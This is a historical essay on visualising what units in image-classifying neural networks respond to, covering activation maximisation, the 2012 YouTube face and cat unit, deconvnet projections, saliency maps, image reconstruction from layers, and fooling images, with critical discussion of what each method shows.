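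Erhan soon went beyond single pictures. In the abstract of a later talk, *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, Erhan described work in progress on showing which changes to an image an upper-layer unit tolerates. Berkes and Wiskott's films had done much the same for their units.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses nearly the same objective as the 2009 formula and follows the same gradient, although its formula omits the fixed norm. Searches from random starts also still need regularisers, and *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) adds one to keep the results close to real images.

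### A face unit without labelled faces

The next well-known synthetic images came from a network trained on much larger pictures. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) asked whether a network could develop a face detector without labels showing which images contain faces. The question was motivated by neuroscience. A "grandmother neuron" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one category or person, such as one's grandmother. Physiologists had recorded cells in the temporal cortex that are highly selective for faces or hands, and perhaps for particular people. If a network could acquire such a unit from unlabelled images, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together by seeing many of them, without instruction or reward.

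Le and colleagues suspected that earlier networks had found only edges and blobs because researchers had kept them small enough to train quickly. They took one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Faces were not especially common in the frames; a standard face detector found one in fewer than 3% of 100,000 small patches.

The network was an autoencoder with about a billion adjustable connections. It repeated a block of three layers three times:

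- Filtering units computed weighted sums over small windows, 18 by 18 pixels at the first stage. Unlike the units of a convolutional network, they did not share weights across positions.
- Pooling units took the square root of the sum of the squares of neighbouring filter outputs, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts.
- Normalising units subtracted the local average and divided by the local strength of the signal.

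For each input x, training lowered the quantity

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

where W₁ holds the weights that encode the input, W₂ those that rebuild it, and Hⱼ the fixed weights of pooling unit j. The first term is the error in rebuilding the input. The second penalises active pooling units, which encourages the network to use few of them at a time and to group similar filters together. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and ε is a small constant. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each.

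After training, Le and colleagues used labelled images to test how well each unit detected faces. Of the 37,000 test images, 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random objects from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the activation was above the threshold, and recorded the best accuracy. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

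Picking the best of many units and thresholds on the same test images inflates the score, but probably not by much here, because the best unit in the same network with random, untrained weights reached only 67.0%. For a stronger comparison, Le and colleagues used each of 100,000 random training images as a simple filter, or template. The best one scored 74%.

They then removed every training image in which the face detector had found a face and retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best template. This is good evidence that the original unit's advantage came from the faces in the videos. The original unit also kept responding to faces that were shifted, resized or turned, though these tests used sets of only ten faces.

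Cats and human bodies are common on YouTube too, so Le and colleagues built a test set for each, with the same proportion of positive images. The best unit for bodies scored about 77% and the best for cats about 75%.

That week, a Google employee concluded in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* that raw computation had become the main limit on machine learning. A follow-up paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), complicated this conclusion. It obtained similar units with three machines full of graphics processors, but the best units in a network about six times larger were less selective. Andrew Ng worked on both the original paper and the follow-up, and Le advised on the follow-up, so it was not a fully independent replication.

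| Classifier | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit with random weights, Le and colleagues | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best template, Le and colleagues | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best trained unit, Le and colleagues | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Best unit, 1.8 billion weights, Coates and colleagues | 88.2% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
| Best unit, 11.2 billion weights, Coates and colleagues | 86.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% |

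Some of Le and colleagues' scores for bodies and cats differ by a few tenths of a point within their paper. Coates and colleagues reweighted a slightly different set of test images to make their scores comparable.

### How the face unit became a story about cats

The paper is mainly about faces, and the cat unit was the least accurate of its three detectors, but the public heard about the cat. Markoff (2012) reported the work in the New York Times the day before the conference opened, in an article titled *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, which appeared with a blurry synthetic image of a cat. The article quotes Jeff Dean, a leader of the project, as saying of the network, "It basically invented the concept of a cat."

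Google's own announcement encouraged this reading. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) compared the network to a "newborn brain" watching YouTube for a week. They wrote that they had expected it to learn common objects and were amused that one unit responded strongly to cats. News reports followed with headlines such as "Self-teaching computers recognize cats" (Owano, 2012) and Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*. The Smithsonian figure is wrong, since the network ran on 1,000 computers with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

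Le and colleagues trained their network without labels, but they used labels afterwards to identify its cat unit. They chose the category "cat" themselves, collected 10,000 labelled cat faces and searched the network for the unit that best separated those faces from other images.

The improvement in object recognition that the articles also mentioned did depend on labels. After further training on labelled ImageNet pictures, the network identified 15.8% of images correctly among some 22,000 categories, up from a previous best of 9.3%. Without the unlabelled stage, the same network reached 13.6%, so learning from unlabelled images accounts for about a third of the gain.

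Ng was more cautious about comparisons with the brain, and in Markoff's article he called the one between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful". But X's *Brain*, a later page by the Google laboratory where the project began, says the work showed that neural networks mirror a key theory of how the brain works. It also says, incorrectly, that the team fed the network "images of cats". The frames came from random videos, and a cat unit would be much less remarkable in a network that had seen only cats.

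### What the synthetic face shows about the unit

Le and colleagues checked the face unit by collecting the 48 test images that activated it most and by searching for the input of norm 1 with the highest activation. They cited Berkes and Wiskott, as well as Erhan and colleagues, for the search method, which produced a ghostly but recognisable face. They concluded that the unit "indeed learns the concept of faces".

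The picture does support part of this. The search had no photographs to copy, so the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth must itself raise the activation. The picture is also some evidence against Erhan and colleagues' worry that high-level units would have no simple picture once the images were larger. But Le and colleagues had picked this unit because it separated faces from other things better than any other unit, so it was an unusually favourable case.

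The synthetic face does not show how often the unit is wrong. An accuracy of 81.7% on 37,000 images means about 6,770 errors. If these were all missed faces, the unit would miss 52% of the faces in the test, and if they were all false alarms, it would respond to every face and to 28% of the other images. A unit at either extreme, or in between, could produce the same synthetic face. Le and colleagues' histograms of the activations for faces and for other images have clearly different peaks, but they overlap.

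Faces made up 35% of the test images. If only 3% of images contained a face, and the unit correctly classified 81.7% of faces and 81.7% of other images, only about one in eight of the images above the threshold would show a face.

A clearer picture also does not mean a more selective unit, as Le and colleagues' templates show. Each template was a weighted sum, so among inputs of equal norm it responded most to its own pattern. If the best template for faces was a frame with a face in it, its optimal stimulus was a perfect photograph of a face, yet it scored only 74%.

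In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) cite Le's work as a claim about grandmother cells based on whether people can interpret a synthetic image. That is a little unfair, since Le and colleagues also measured accuracy, but the general objection is sound. On a strict definition, a grandmother unit responds more to every member of its category than to anything else, and the face unit falls well short of that.

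Gale and colleagues found an even wider gap in AlexNet. Of the 60 photographs that most excited one hidden unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so a researcher looking only at these images would call it a butterfly detector. The other 1,182 monarch photographs that the network classified correctly excited the unit less, and 72 of them did not activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also asked volunteers to name the objects in synthetic images made for AlexNet's units. All the volunteers saw dogs in the images for one hidden unit. The photograph that excited this unit most did show a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the unit's preferred category was "monitor" on a measure that compares its average response to each category with its average response to everything else.

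## Working back from real photographs: projection and reconstruction, 2013–2014

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, at New York University, wanted to understand the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition so that they could improve on it without relying on trial and error. In 2013 they objected that activation maximisation needs a carefully chosen starting image and does not show the range of inputs that a unit accepts. Quoc Le and others had tried to measure that range in 2010 with second derivatives, following Berkes and Wiskott, but Zeiler and Fergus thought that units in higher layers were too complicated for a quadratic approximation. They started instead from dataset examples, the photographs that activate a feature map most strongly, and worked backwards to find what in each photograph had caused the response.

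### Projecting one activation down to the pixels

Their tool was a *deconvolutional network*, or deconvnet, which runs the operations of a convolutional network in reverse. Zeiler and others had designed it a few years earlier for learning features without labels. In the 2013 experiments it learns nothing and simply borrows the kernels of the trained classifier. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run a photograph through the classifier. In every max-pooling region, record which position held the largest activation. These records are the "switches".
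2. In the layer of interest, keep one activation and set all the others to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch indicates, with zeros elsewhere.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: for each remaining value, add a copy of the kernel, multiplied by that value, to the layer below. In practice this means convolving with a flipped kernel.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer down to the pixels.

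The toy network with three pixels and the filter (3, 4) shows what the filter and the image each contribute to a projection. For the image (1, 0, 2), the two sums are 3 and 8, so the switch records the second position. The projection returns the 8 to that position and multiplies it by the filter, which puts 24 and 32 in pixels 2 and 3 and gives (0, 24, 32). For the image (2, 1, 0), the sums are 10 and 3, and the projection is (30, 40, 0). Both projections contain the filter's pattern, placed where the image produced the larger sum. In a deep network, switches at several layers arrange many such patterns, and the result looks like a small piece of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out.

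Zeiler and Fergus projected activations back to pixels for a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5, using the nine strongest activations of each map across the ImageNet validation images. They printed the projections beside the matching patches of the photographs. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had maps for textures such as mesh, and for printed text. Layer 4 maps were more specific to particular categories, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 maps covered whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. Because the selection was random, this progression can't have come from picking the most attractive maps.

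The nine projections for a map usually resembled one another more than the nine patches did. For the fifth-layer map whose patches shared only a grassy background, the projections omitted the varied objects in front and showed the grass, which someone looking at the patches alone could easily have missed.

Zeiler and Fergus also made projections at intervals during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training set, but the upper layers took 40 to 50, which they saw as a reason not to stop training early.

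### Repairing the 2012 network

Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in the first two layers of Krizhevsky and colleagues' design. The first-layer kernels were mostly very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The projections from the second layer contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. They attributed the aliasing to the first layer's *stride*, the distance a kernel moves at each step, which was 4 pixels. They reduced the stride to 2 pixels and the kernels from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The aliasing disappeared, and fewer first-layer kernels were "dead".

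The revised network also classified images more accurately. Their copy of the 2012 network left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 18.1% of the validation images, compared with 16.5% for the revised network. The error for the top guess alone fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

This was the clearest practical result of any visualisation experiment up to that time, but the pictures may not account for all of the improvement. The revised network also had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where Krizhevsky and colleagues had left some out to split the network across two processors. Zeiler and Fergus do not report a version with only the new kernels and stride. One of the two faults was also visible in the printed first-layer kernels, which can be viewed without a deconvnet.

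Zeiler entered the 2013 ImageNet competition through a company, Clarifai, and won the classification task. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, Clarifai's best entry had an error of 11.2%, or 11.7% without extra training data, compared with 13.0% for the next team. According to the entry's description, deconvnet pictures made it "clearer what makes the model perform" and guided the choice of architecture. Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures this way in a separate entry, which had an error of 13.5%. Neither description compares this approach with choosing an architecture without the pictures.

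### Covering parts of the photograph

To check that the projections pointed to the right part of a photograph, Zeiler and Fergus ran an *occlusion test*. They slid a grey square across the photograph and, at each position, recorded the most probable class, the probability of the correct class, and the total activation of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. If the projection was right, the map's activation should drop when the square hid the structure shown in the projection.

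In the three published examples, the classifier used the object itself and not just its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Hiding the face lowered both the map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's answer became "tennis ball".

In the other two photographs, the strongest map and the classifier depended on different regions. In one, of a car with text on it, the strongest map responded to the text, but the probability of the correct label, "car wheel", depended most on the wheel. In the other, of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest map responded to the faces and the classifier to the dog. A picture of the most active feature can be accurate and still reveal little about why the network gave its answer.

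The test is better at checking where a feature is in the image than what the feature is. Hiding a dog's face would lower a unit's activation whether the unit responds to eyes, fur or whole faces.

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network treats the same part of different animals alike. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they covered the left eye, the right eye, the nose and random places in turn, and noted which activations rose and which fell. In layer 5, these changes were more consistent between dogs when they covered an eye or the nose (scores of 0.067 to 0.079, where lower means more consistent) than when they covered random places (0.107). In layer 7 there was hardly any difference, which they suggested might be because that layer distinguishes between breeds.

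### The projection is almost the input gradient

A month after Zeiler and Fergus's report, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) at Oxford showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, layer by layer, that the deconvnet does nearly the same calculation as backpropagation. Backpropagation carries a gradient through a convolution by convolving it with the flipped kernel, the same operation as the deconvnet's filtering step. It carries the gradient through max pooling by sending each value to the position that held the maximum, as the deconvnet's switches do.

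Backpropagation and the deconvnet differ only at the ReLU. When a ReLU's input is negative, small changes to it have no effect, so backpropagation blocks the returning signal wherever the *forward input* was negative. The deconvnet blocks it wherever the *returning signal* is negative, regardless of the forward input. The three-unit example shows the difference, and its last column shows a later method that applies both rules.

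| Unit | Forward input | Returning signal | Gradient | Deconvnet | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B was off for this photograph and had no influence on the chosen activation, but the deconvnet still draws its pattern. Unit C was on and lowered the chosen activation. The gradient keeps this effect as a negative value, but the deconvnet discards it.

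In the 2014 conference version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged the similarity to backpropagation. They added that their procedure also omits the network's contrast normalisation, and that they had tried blocking by the forward input but got much less clear pictures. Clearer pictures are a weak reason to prefer their rule, because the gradient has a definite meaning, namely how fast the activation changes with each pixel, and the deconvnet's output has no equally simple interpretation.

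Simonyan and colleagues made *saliency maps* by taking the gradient of a class score with respect to one photograph and keeping, for each pixel, the largest absolute value among the three colours. The map is brightest where a small change to the photograph would affect the score most. Each map takes a single backward pass. In the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects, they fitted boxes around the bright areas, using a network that had not been trained on location labels. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the only other team, which did train on locations.

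The last column of the table shows *guided backpropagation*, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Their network had no max pooling and therefore no switches, so in principle they could run the deconvnet without a photograph. This worked for the first three layers but produced no sharp or recognisable structure in higher ones. They reasoned that a higher unit responds to many different patterns, so no single image can represent them all, and a photograph is needed to select one pattern. Guided backpropagation uses the forward inputs of the ReLUs to make this selection, and it produced sharp pictures with or without switches.

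### How much of the picture comes from the unit

When a method takes more information from the photograph, its picture can depend less on the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this some years later in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They ran a photograph through AlexNet and stored the switches and the on-or-off state of every ReLU. They then made three pictures by running the backward pass from the most active unit in a layer, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of all the units. If the pictures described units, the three should have looked different, but they barely differed, especially in the deepest layers. This was true for the deconvnet, the gradient and combinations of the two such as guided backpropagation.

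So most of the picture comes from the stored positions and states. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared this to a known property of the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Keeping the position of every wave but randomising their strengths leaves the edges of the original image visible.

This also limits what saliency maps can show. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a map picks out whatever main object the network has detected, almost regardless of which class score the map is computed from. The gradient was still good at locating objects. On 4,276 photographs with hand-marked objects, regions derived from AlexNet's gradients had an average overlap score of 57% with the marked objects. The deconvnet scored 48%, hardly better than the 46% for a fixed blob used on every photograph.

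Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's network, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones, so the original pictures may have depended somewhat more on the unit. Even so, the 2013 projections are weaker evidence about a unit than they seemed, since another unit in the same place might have given nearly the same pictures. The choice of photographs does depend on the unit, because each one excites it strongly, so the nine grassy patches remain evidence that the fifth-layer map had something to do with grass.

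### Reconstructing a photograph from a whole layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi had already worked on a method that takes no switches from the photograph. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), they asked how much of an image one can recover from a layer's activations alone. They described the deconvnet as a study of how a network arrives at an output, and their own method as a study of what information the output preserves.

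They ran a photograph through the network, stored all the activations of one layer as a list Φ₀, and put the photograph aside. Starting from random noise, they then searched for an image x whose own activations Φ(x) matched the list. Apart from a scaling factor, the quantity they minimised was

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + a Σ |xᵢ|⁶ + b V(x)

The first term is Linden and Kindermann's squared error from 1989, with a whole layer's response to a real photograph as the target. The other two terms are regularisers, with strengths a and b. The sixth power keeps pixel values within a normal range, because a pixel twice as far from the average adds 64 times as much to the penalty.

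V(x) is a version of *total variation*, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation usually adds up the sizes of the differences, so a rise from 0 to 1 gets a penalty of 1 whether it happens in one step or in four steps of 0.25. With this form, the reconstructions had isolated spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi squared the differences instead. The single step still gets a penalty of 1, but the four small steps together get only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, which pushes the search towards gradual changes. This removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

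They applied the method to each stage of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 photographs not used to train it. To measure the error, they divided the distance between the activations for the reconstruction and the original photograph by the average distance between the activations for different photographs. An error of 20% means that the reconstruction is one-fifth as far from its target as a typical unrelated photograph.

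| Layer | Numbers in the list | Error | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 290,400 | 10.0% | Nearly the original photograph |
| Fifth convolutional layer, after pooling | 9,216 | 19.0% | The same scene, but fuzzy |
| Second fully connected layer, after the ReLU | 4,096 | 15.5% | Similar parts, sometimes repeated in other places and sizes |
| Class scores | 1,000 | 8.5% | A rough sketch with some of the same parts |

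The photograph consists of 154,587 numbers, so it is not very surprising that the first layer kept nearly everything. The convolutional layers kept the layout of the scene even after reducing the photograph to 9,216 numbers. The fully connected layers lost much of the layout but kept the parts. Reconstructions of a flamingo from these layers showed several flamingos or pieces of flamingo, which suggests that the layers encode the presence of certain parts but not their position or number. An abstract pattern unlike anything in the ImageNet classes also left recognisable traces in every layer.

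Contrary to Mahendran and Vedaldi's expectations, the deep network was not much harder to invert than HOG, an older hand-designed description of an image that records the directions of its edges. Their error for HOG was 28%. The low error for the class scores does not mean that the last reconstruction looks most like the photograph, because the error compares activations rather than pixels, and there are only 1,000 activations to match.

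The regulariser also strongly affects how the deep reconstructions look, because many images share nearly the same activations and the regulariser determines which of them the search finds. Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothness penalty 100 times stronger for the deepest layers than for the first ones because the results were easier to interpret. With a much weaker penalty, the activations matched at least as well, but the image barely resembled a natural one.

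Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the reconstructions further in a longer paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015). When they used a suitable regulariser, the network put more than 80% of the reconstructions from most layers in the same class as the original photograph, including odd-looking ones from deep layers. Thirteen volunteers also compared reconstructions made with different penalties and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least some regularisation at every layer tested, and strong regularisation for the deepest. Their choices support the claim that regularisers make the images easier to read, but cannot show that regularisers make the images more faithful to the network.

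The longer paper also reports some consistent distortions. Reconstructions from fully connected layers often contained large green areas. The researchers attributed these to the networks, because the regulariser treats all colours alike. In a reconstruction from a deeper network with 16 layers of weights, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) inverted layers another way, by training a second network to turn activations back into images. They could recover the colours and rough outlines of a photograph from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. Once trained, such a network produces an image much faster than a search does. Mahendran and Vedaldi objected that it tends to return an average of all the images that fit the activations, whereas repeated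 searches from different starting noise show how much those images can differ.

Reconstruction avoids copying positions from the photograph, but it still needs the photograph to provide the target. The result reflects how thousands of units responded together to that one image, and does not show what any single unit detects. It also does not show which of the preserved information the network uses. Mahendran and Vedaldi found traces of details such as the particular look of one fox even in the class scores, though a classifier does not need to record them.

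None of these methods shows what a network would produce for "goose" in general. That requires working without a source photograph, as Simonyan and colleagues did in another part of their 2013 paper.

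## Images of whole object classes, and why they needed constraints, 2013–2015

In December 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to the output units of an ImageNet classifier. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. The resulting *class images* showed what the classifier had learned about whole categories. Each output unit has a known category, so they did not have to search for the right unit, as Le and colleagues had done for cats.

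### Class images from a blank start

The network was similar to AlexNet, with fewer units in some layers and a slightly lower error rate. For a class c, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S_c(I) is the score for the class before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values.

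The penalty replaces the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues had used. For the two-pixel unit with weights (3, 4), the best image is (3, 4) divided by 2λ. Setting λ to 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8), as the fixed norm did, and setting it to 1.25 gives the same pattern at twice the strength. In a deep network, λ can also change the pattern, as the norm did for Berkes and Wiskott's quadratic units. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, kept the fixed norm because without it a search may just raise the contrast. They also avoided gradients so that neuroscientists could run the same search on living cells.

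Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros. They had subtracted the average training image from every photograph used to train the network, so an image of zeros represented that average. They added the average back to the finished picture.

They remarked that a single image captured different aspects of a class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) mention dog faces, fox ears and cup handles among the recognisable parts, and note that features such as the ears recur throughout an image. In a 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a search that changes pixels one by one can easily raise the score by adding another small, typical part, but has trouble coordinating changes across the whole image. The scattered ears therefore do not show whether the network had also learned how the parts of a fox fit together.

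Simonyan and colleagues wrote that the images depict "the notion of a class" that the network had memorised. They did not test whether people could name the classes from the images, which directly support only the weaker claim that certain parts raise the class score.

### Maximising the score or the probability

A classifier converts scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The probability of a class can therefore rise because the other scores fall. Suppose a network has only three classes:

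| Image | Goose score | Duck score | Car score | Probability of goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47% |
| Other scores lowered | 2 | −2 | −2 | 96% |
| Goose score raised | 6 | 2 | 0 | 98% |

The second image contains no more evidence of a goose than the first, but its probability is almost as high as the third's. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score to avoid this problem. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of their reasoning.

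Another possible explanation for the poor results is that the gradient was too small at the start of the search. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. If 1,000 classes start out equally likely, each has a probability of 0.001, so the gradient is a thousand times smaller than that of the logarithm and the search may hardly move. The probability and its logarithm have the same maximum, so if using the logarithm gives better pictures, the problem was in the search. The evidence is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues' survey reports that the logarithm worked well, though in a method that also used a learned image generator as a constraint. Olah and colleagues tried a similar reformulation for *Feature Visualization* and found it no better than the plain probability.

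The raw score also has a drawback. According to the survey, an image made to raise the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, because the two animals look alike. So the raw score is suited to finding out what counts towards a class, while the probability is suited to finding out what separates that class from similar ones.

### Why an unconstrained search ends in noise

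The survey shows a typical result of a search without a penalty. The image looks like fine-grained noise, but a network very similar to AlexNet classifies it as "bell pepper".

Part of the reason is that photographs occupy a tiny fraction of the space of possible images, which has 150,528 dimensions for this kind of network. Training adjusts the network's scores for about 1.2 million photographs, but the network also scores every other image in that space, and training doesn't test those scores. An unconstrained search will probably leave the region of photographs, because far more directions lead out of it than along it.

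In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that high-scoring images are easy to find because networks behave much like weighted sums, in which many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit sums all 150,528 numbers in an image, with weights whose average size is 0.01. If each number changes by only 0.01, in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by about 15. No single change is visible, and the pattern looks like noise.

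One test used random noise and counted any class probability above 50% as an error. A network with hidden layers made this error on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A simple model with no hidden layers made it on 59.8%. So the problem is not confined to deep networks, although many had assumed it was.

The argument from weighted sums does not explain why the noise is so fine-grained. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) proposed an explanation based on the network's first layer. On ordinary photographs, the five kernels for the coarsest stripes had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest stripes only 5.4. For both kinds to affect a second-layer unit equally, the weights from the fine kernels would have to be about 17 times as large. Raising a fine kernel's activation would then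 have about 17 times the effect of raising a coarse kernel's by the same amount, so the gradient would favour fine stripes. They called this hypothesis tentative. Olah and colleagues attribute the noise instead to backpropagation through pooling, or through kernels that move several pixels at a time, which adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient. They too say that the noise is not fully understood.

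### Fooling images

In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and others reported that an imperceptible change to a photograph could make a network give it a completely different label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images from scratch instead of altering photographs, and had hoped to produce recognisable ones. They used three search methods, two of which imitated evolution and used no gradients.

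In the evolutionary methods, the program kept the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly chose one of these images at random, changed it slightly, and ran the result through the network. If the network gave the new image a higher probability for any class than it had given that class's current best, the new image replaced the old one.

The first method changed pixel values directly, starting from random noise. The second evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position. These networks tend to produce regular patterns. For example, passing the horizontal position through a bell-shaped curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other. Users of the website PicBreeder had already bred recognisable images with the second method by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and an ImageNet classifier often gave these images suitable labels.

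On a network trained to read handwritten digits, both methods reached 99.99% confidence with images that looked nothing like digits, the first in fewer than 50 rounds. The results for a version of AlexNet were more varied:

| Images | Median confidence of AlexNet |
|---|---|
| Evolved pixel by pixel, 20,000 rounds | 21.6% |
| Evolved as regular patterns, 5,000 rounds | 88.1% |
| Real photographs, correctly classified | 86.7% |
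| Real photographs, all | 60.3% |

For 45 classes, even the pixel-by-pixel method produced images that looked like television static but that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The third method, gradient ascent on the class probability, produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues called all of these *fooling images*.

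The regular patterns often made some sense once a person knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had raised it. They concluded that the network relied more on parts and textures than on an object's overall structure. They argued that if it had learned that structure properly, many rows of buttons should have lowered its confidence.

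Many of the images also got the same label from networks other than the one used to make them. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to an average of 64% of the images, although both did so with over 99% confidence for only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to about a fifth. So the images contain some patterns that several networks respond to and others that only one does.

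Nguyen and colleagues then tried retraining with counterexamples, as Lewis had done with melodies in 1988. They put the fooling images in a new class, retrained the network, and evolved new images to fool it. They repeated this for the digit network until they had trained 15 networks. The last still gave the new images a median confidence of 99.15%, although a quarter of its training images were fooling images.

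Retraining seemed to work better on ImageNet, where it reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures as fooling images. It had learned to detect the style of the regular patterns, so the drop in confidence is weak evidence of how it would treat other unfamiliar images.

Their main explanation was the difference between a *discriminative* model and a *generative* one. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, and so divides the whole space of images into classes. The region for "starfish" can extend far beyond any photograph of a starfish, and an image deep inside that region can get a high probability for the label. A generative model also learns p(x), how probable the image itself is, so it could lower its confidence in a label when the image is improbable. In 2014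 no generative model could handle ImageNet well enough to test this.

### Whether people recognise anything in them

Nguyen and colleagues described the images as "completely unrecognizable to humans", but did not measure this. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 48 of the regular patterns to 200 people. The participants guessed which of two labels the network had given each pattern, and were right 74% of the time.

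The choice was easy, because the wrong label came at random from the other images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that Zhou and Firestone's participants agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images when choosing among all 48 labels, where guessing would give 2%. In a new experiment on ten of the images, Dujmović and colleagues offered the network's label alongside three wrong labels that shared an obvious feature with the picture. One image, which the network labelled "volcano", showed a bright orange curve, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

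"Unrecognizable" was somewhat too strong, because many of the images contain a colour or shape that narrows down the possible classes. For most of these images, though, people could not identify the class from that clue, while the network did so with near certainty.

### Watching units respond to a camera

The supplement to the 2014 paper describes a first attempt to make the gradient images readable. With a penalty on pixel strength, the average confidence fell slightly, to 98.6%, and the images became more recognisable. With more blurring, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were clearer. Yosinski, Clune and Nguyen developed this approach further with Thomas Fuchs and Hod Lipson in their June 2015 paper, the same month Google published its images of bananas and dumbbells.

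"Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization" (2015) introduced two tools. The first displays every activation in a network similar to AlexNet as it processes live webcam video. The fifth layer, for example, appears as 256 small grey squares, one for each feature map, and each square brightens where its map is active. When the user selects a map, the program also shows synthetic images generated to activate it strongly, the nine image patches that activate it most, and deconvnet projections of those patches.

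Users could test a guess about a unit by moving, covering or swapping objects in front of the camera. Yosinski and colleagues were surprised to find units in the fourth and fifth layers that responded to faces, text, flowers and fruit, because they had expected each concept to be spread over many units. ImageNet has no class for faces or text, so the network had presumably learned to detect them because they help identify other things. The top nine patches for one map all showed human faces, but the map also responded to a cat on camera and to a photograph of lions.

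A second map responded most strongly to dog faces, and also to flowers on a blanket. The synthetic images partly showed flowers, revealing a response that was not visible in the usual dataset examples, since none of the map's top nine patches contained flowers.

The 1,000 classes leave out most household objects, so the correct label for a typical webcam view was often missing. Yosinski and colleagues expected low, steady probabilities for such views. The probabilities were low, but they changed considerably with tiny changes in the picture, often just from camera noise. The last three layers were all sensitive to such changes, while the fifth layer was much steadier.

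### Four regularisers

The second tool makes synthetic images. After each step along the gradient, it applies an operation r that makes the image a little more regular:

new image = r(old image + step size × input gradient)

This allows operations that no one could easily write as a penalty. Yosinski and colleagues used four of them, each aimed at a particular fault:

| Operation | What it does | What it suppresses |
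|---|---|---|
| Decay | Shrinks every pixel value by a small fraction | A few extreme pixels that dominate the image |
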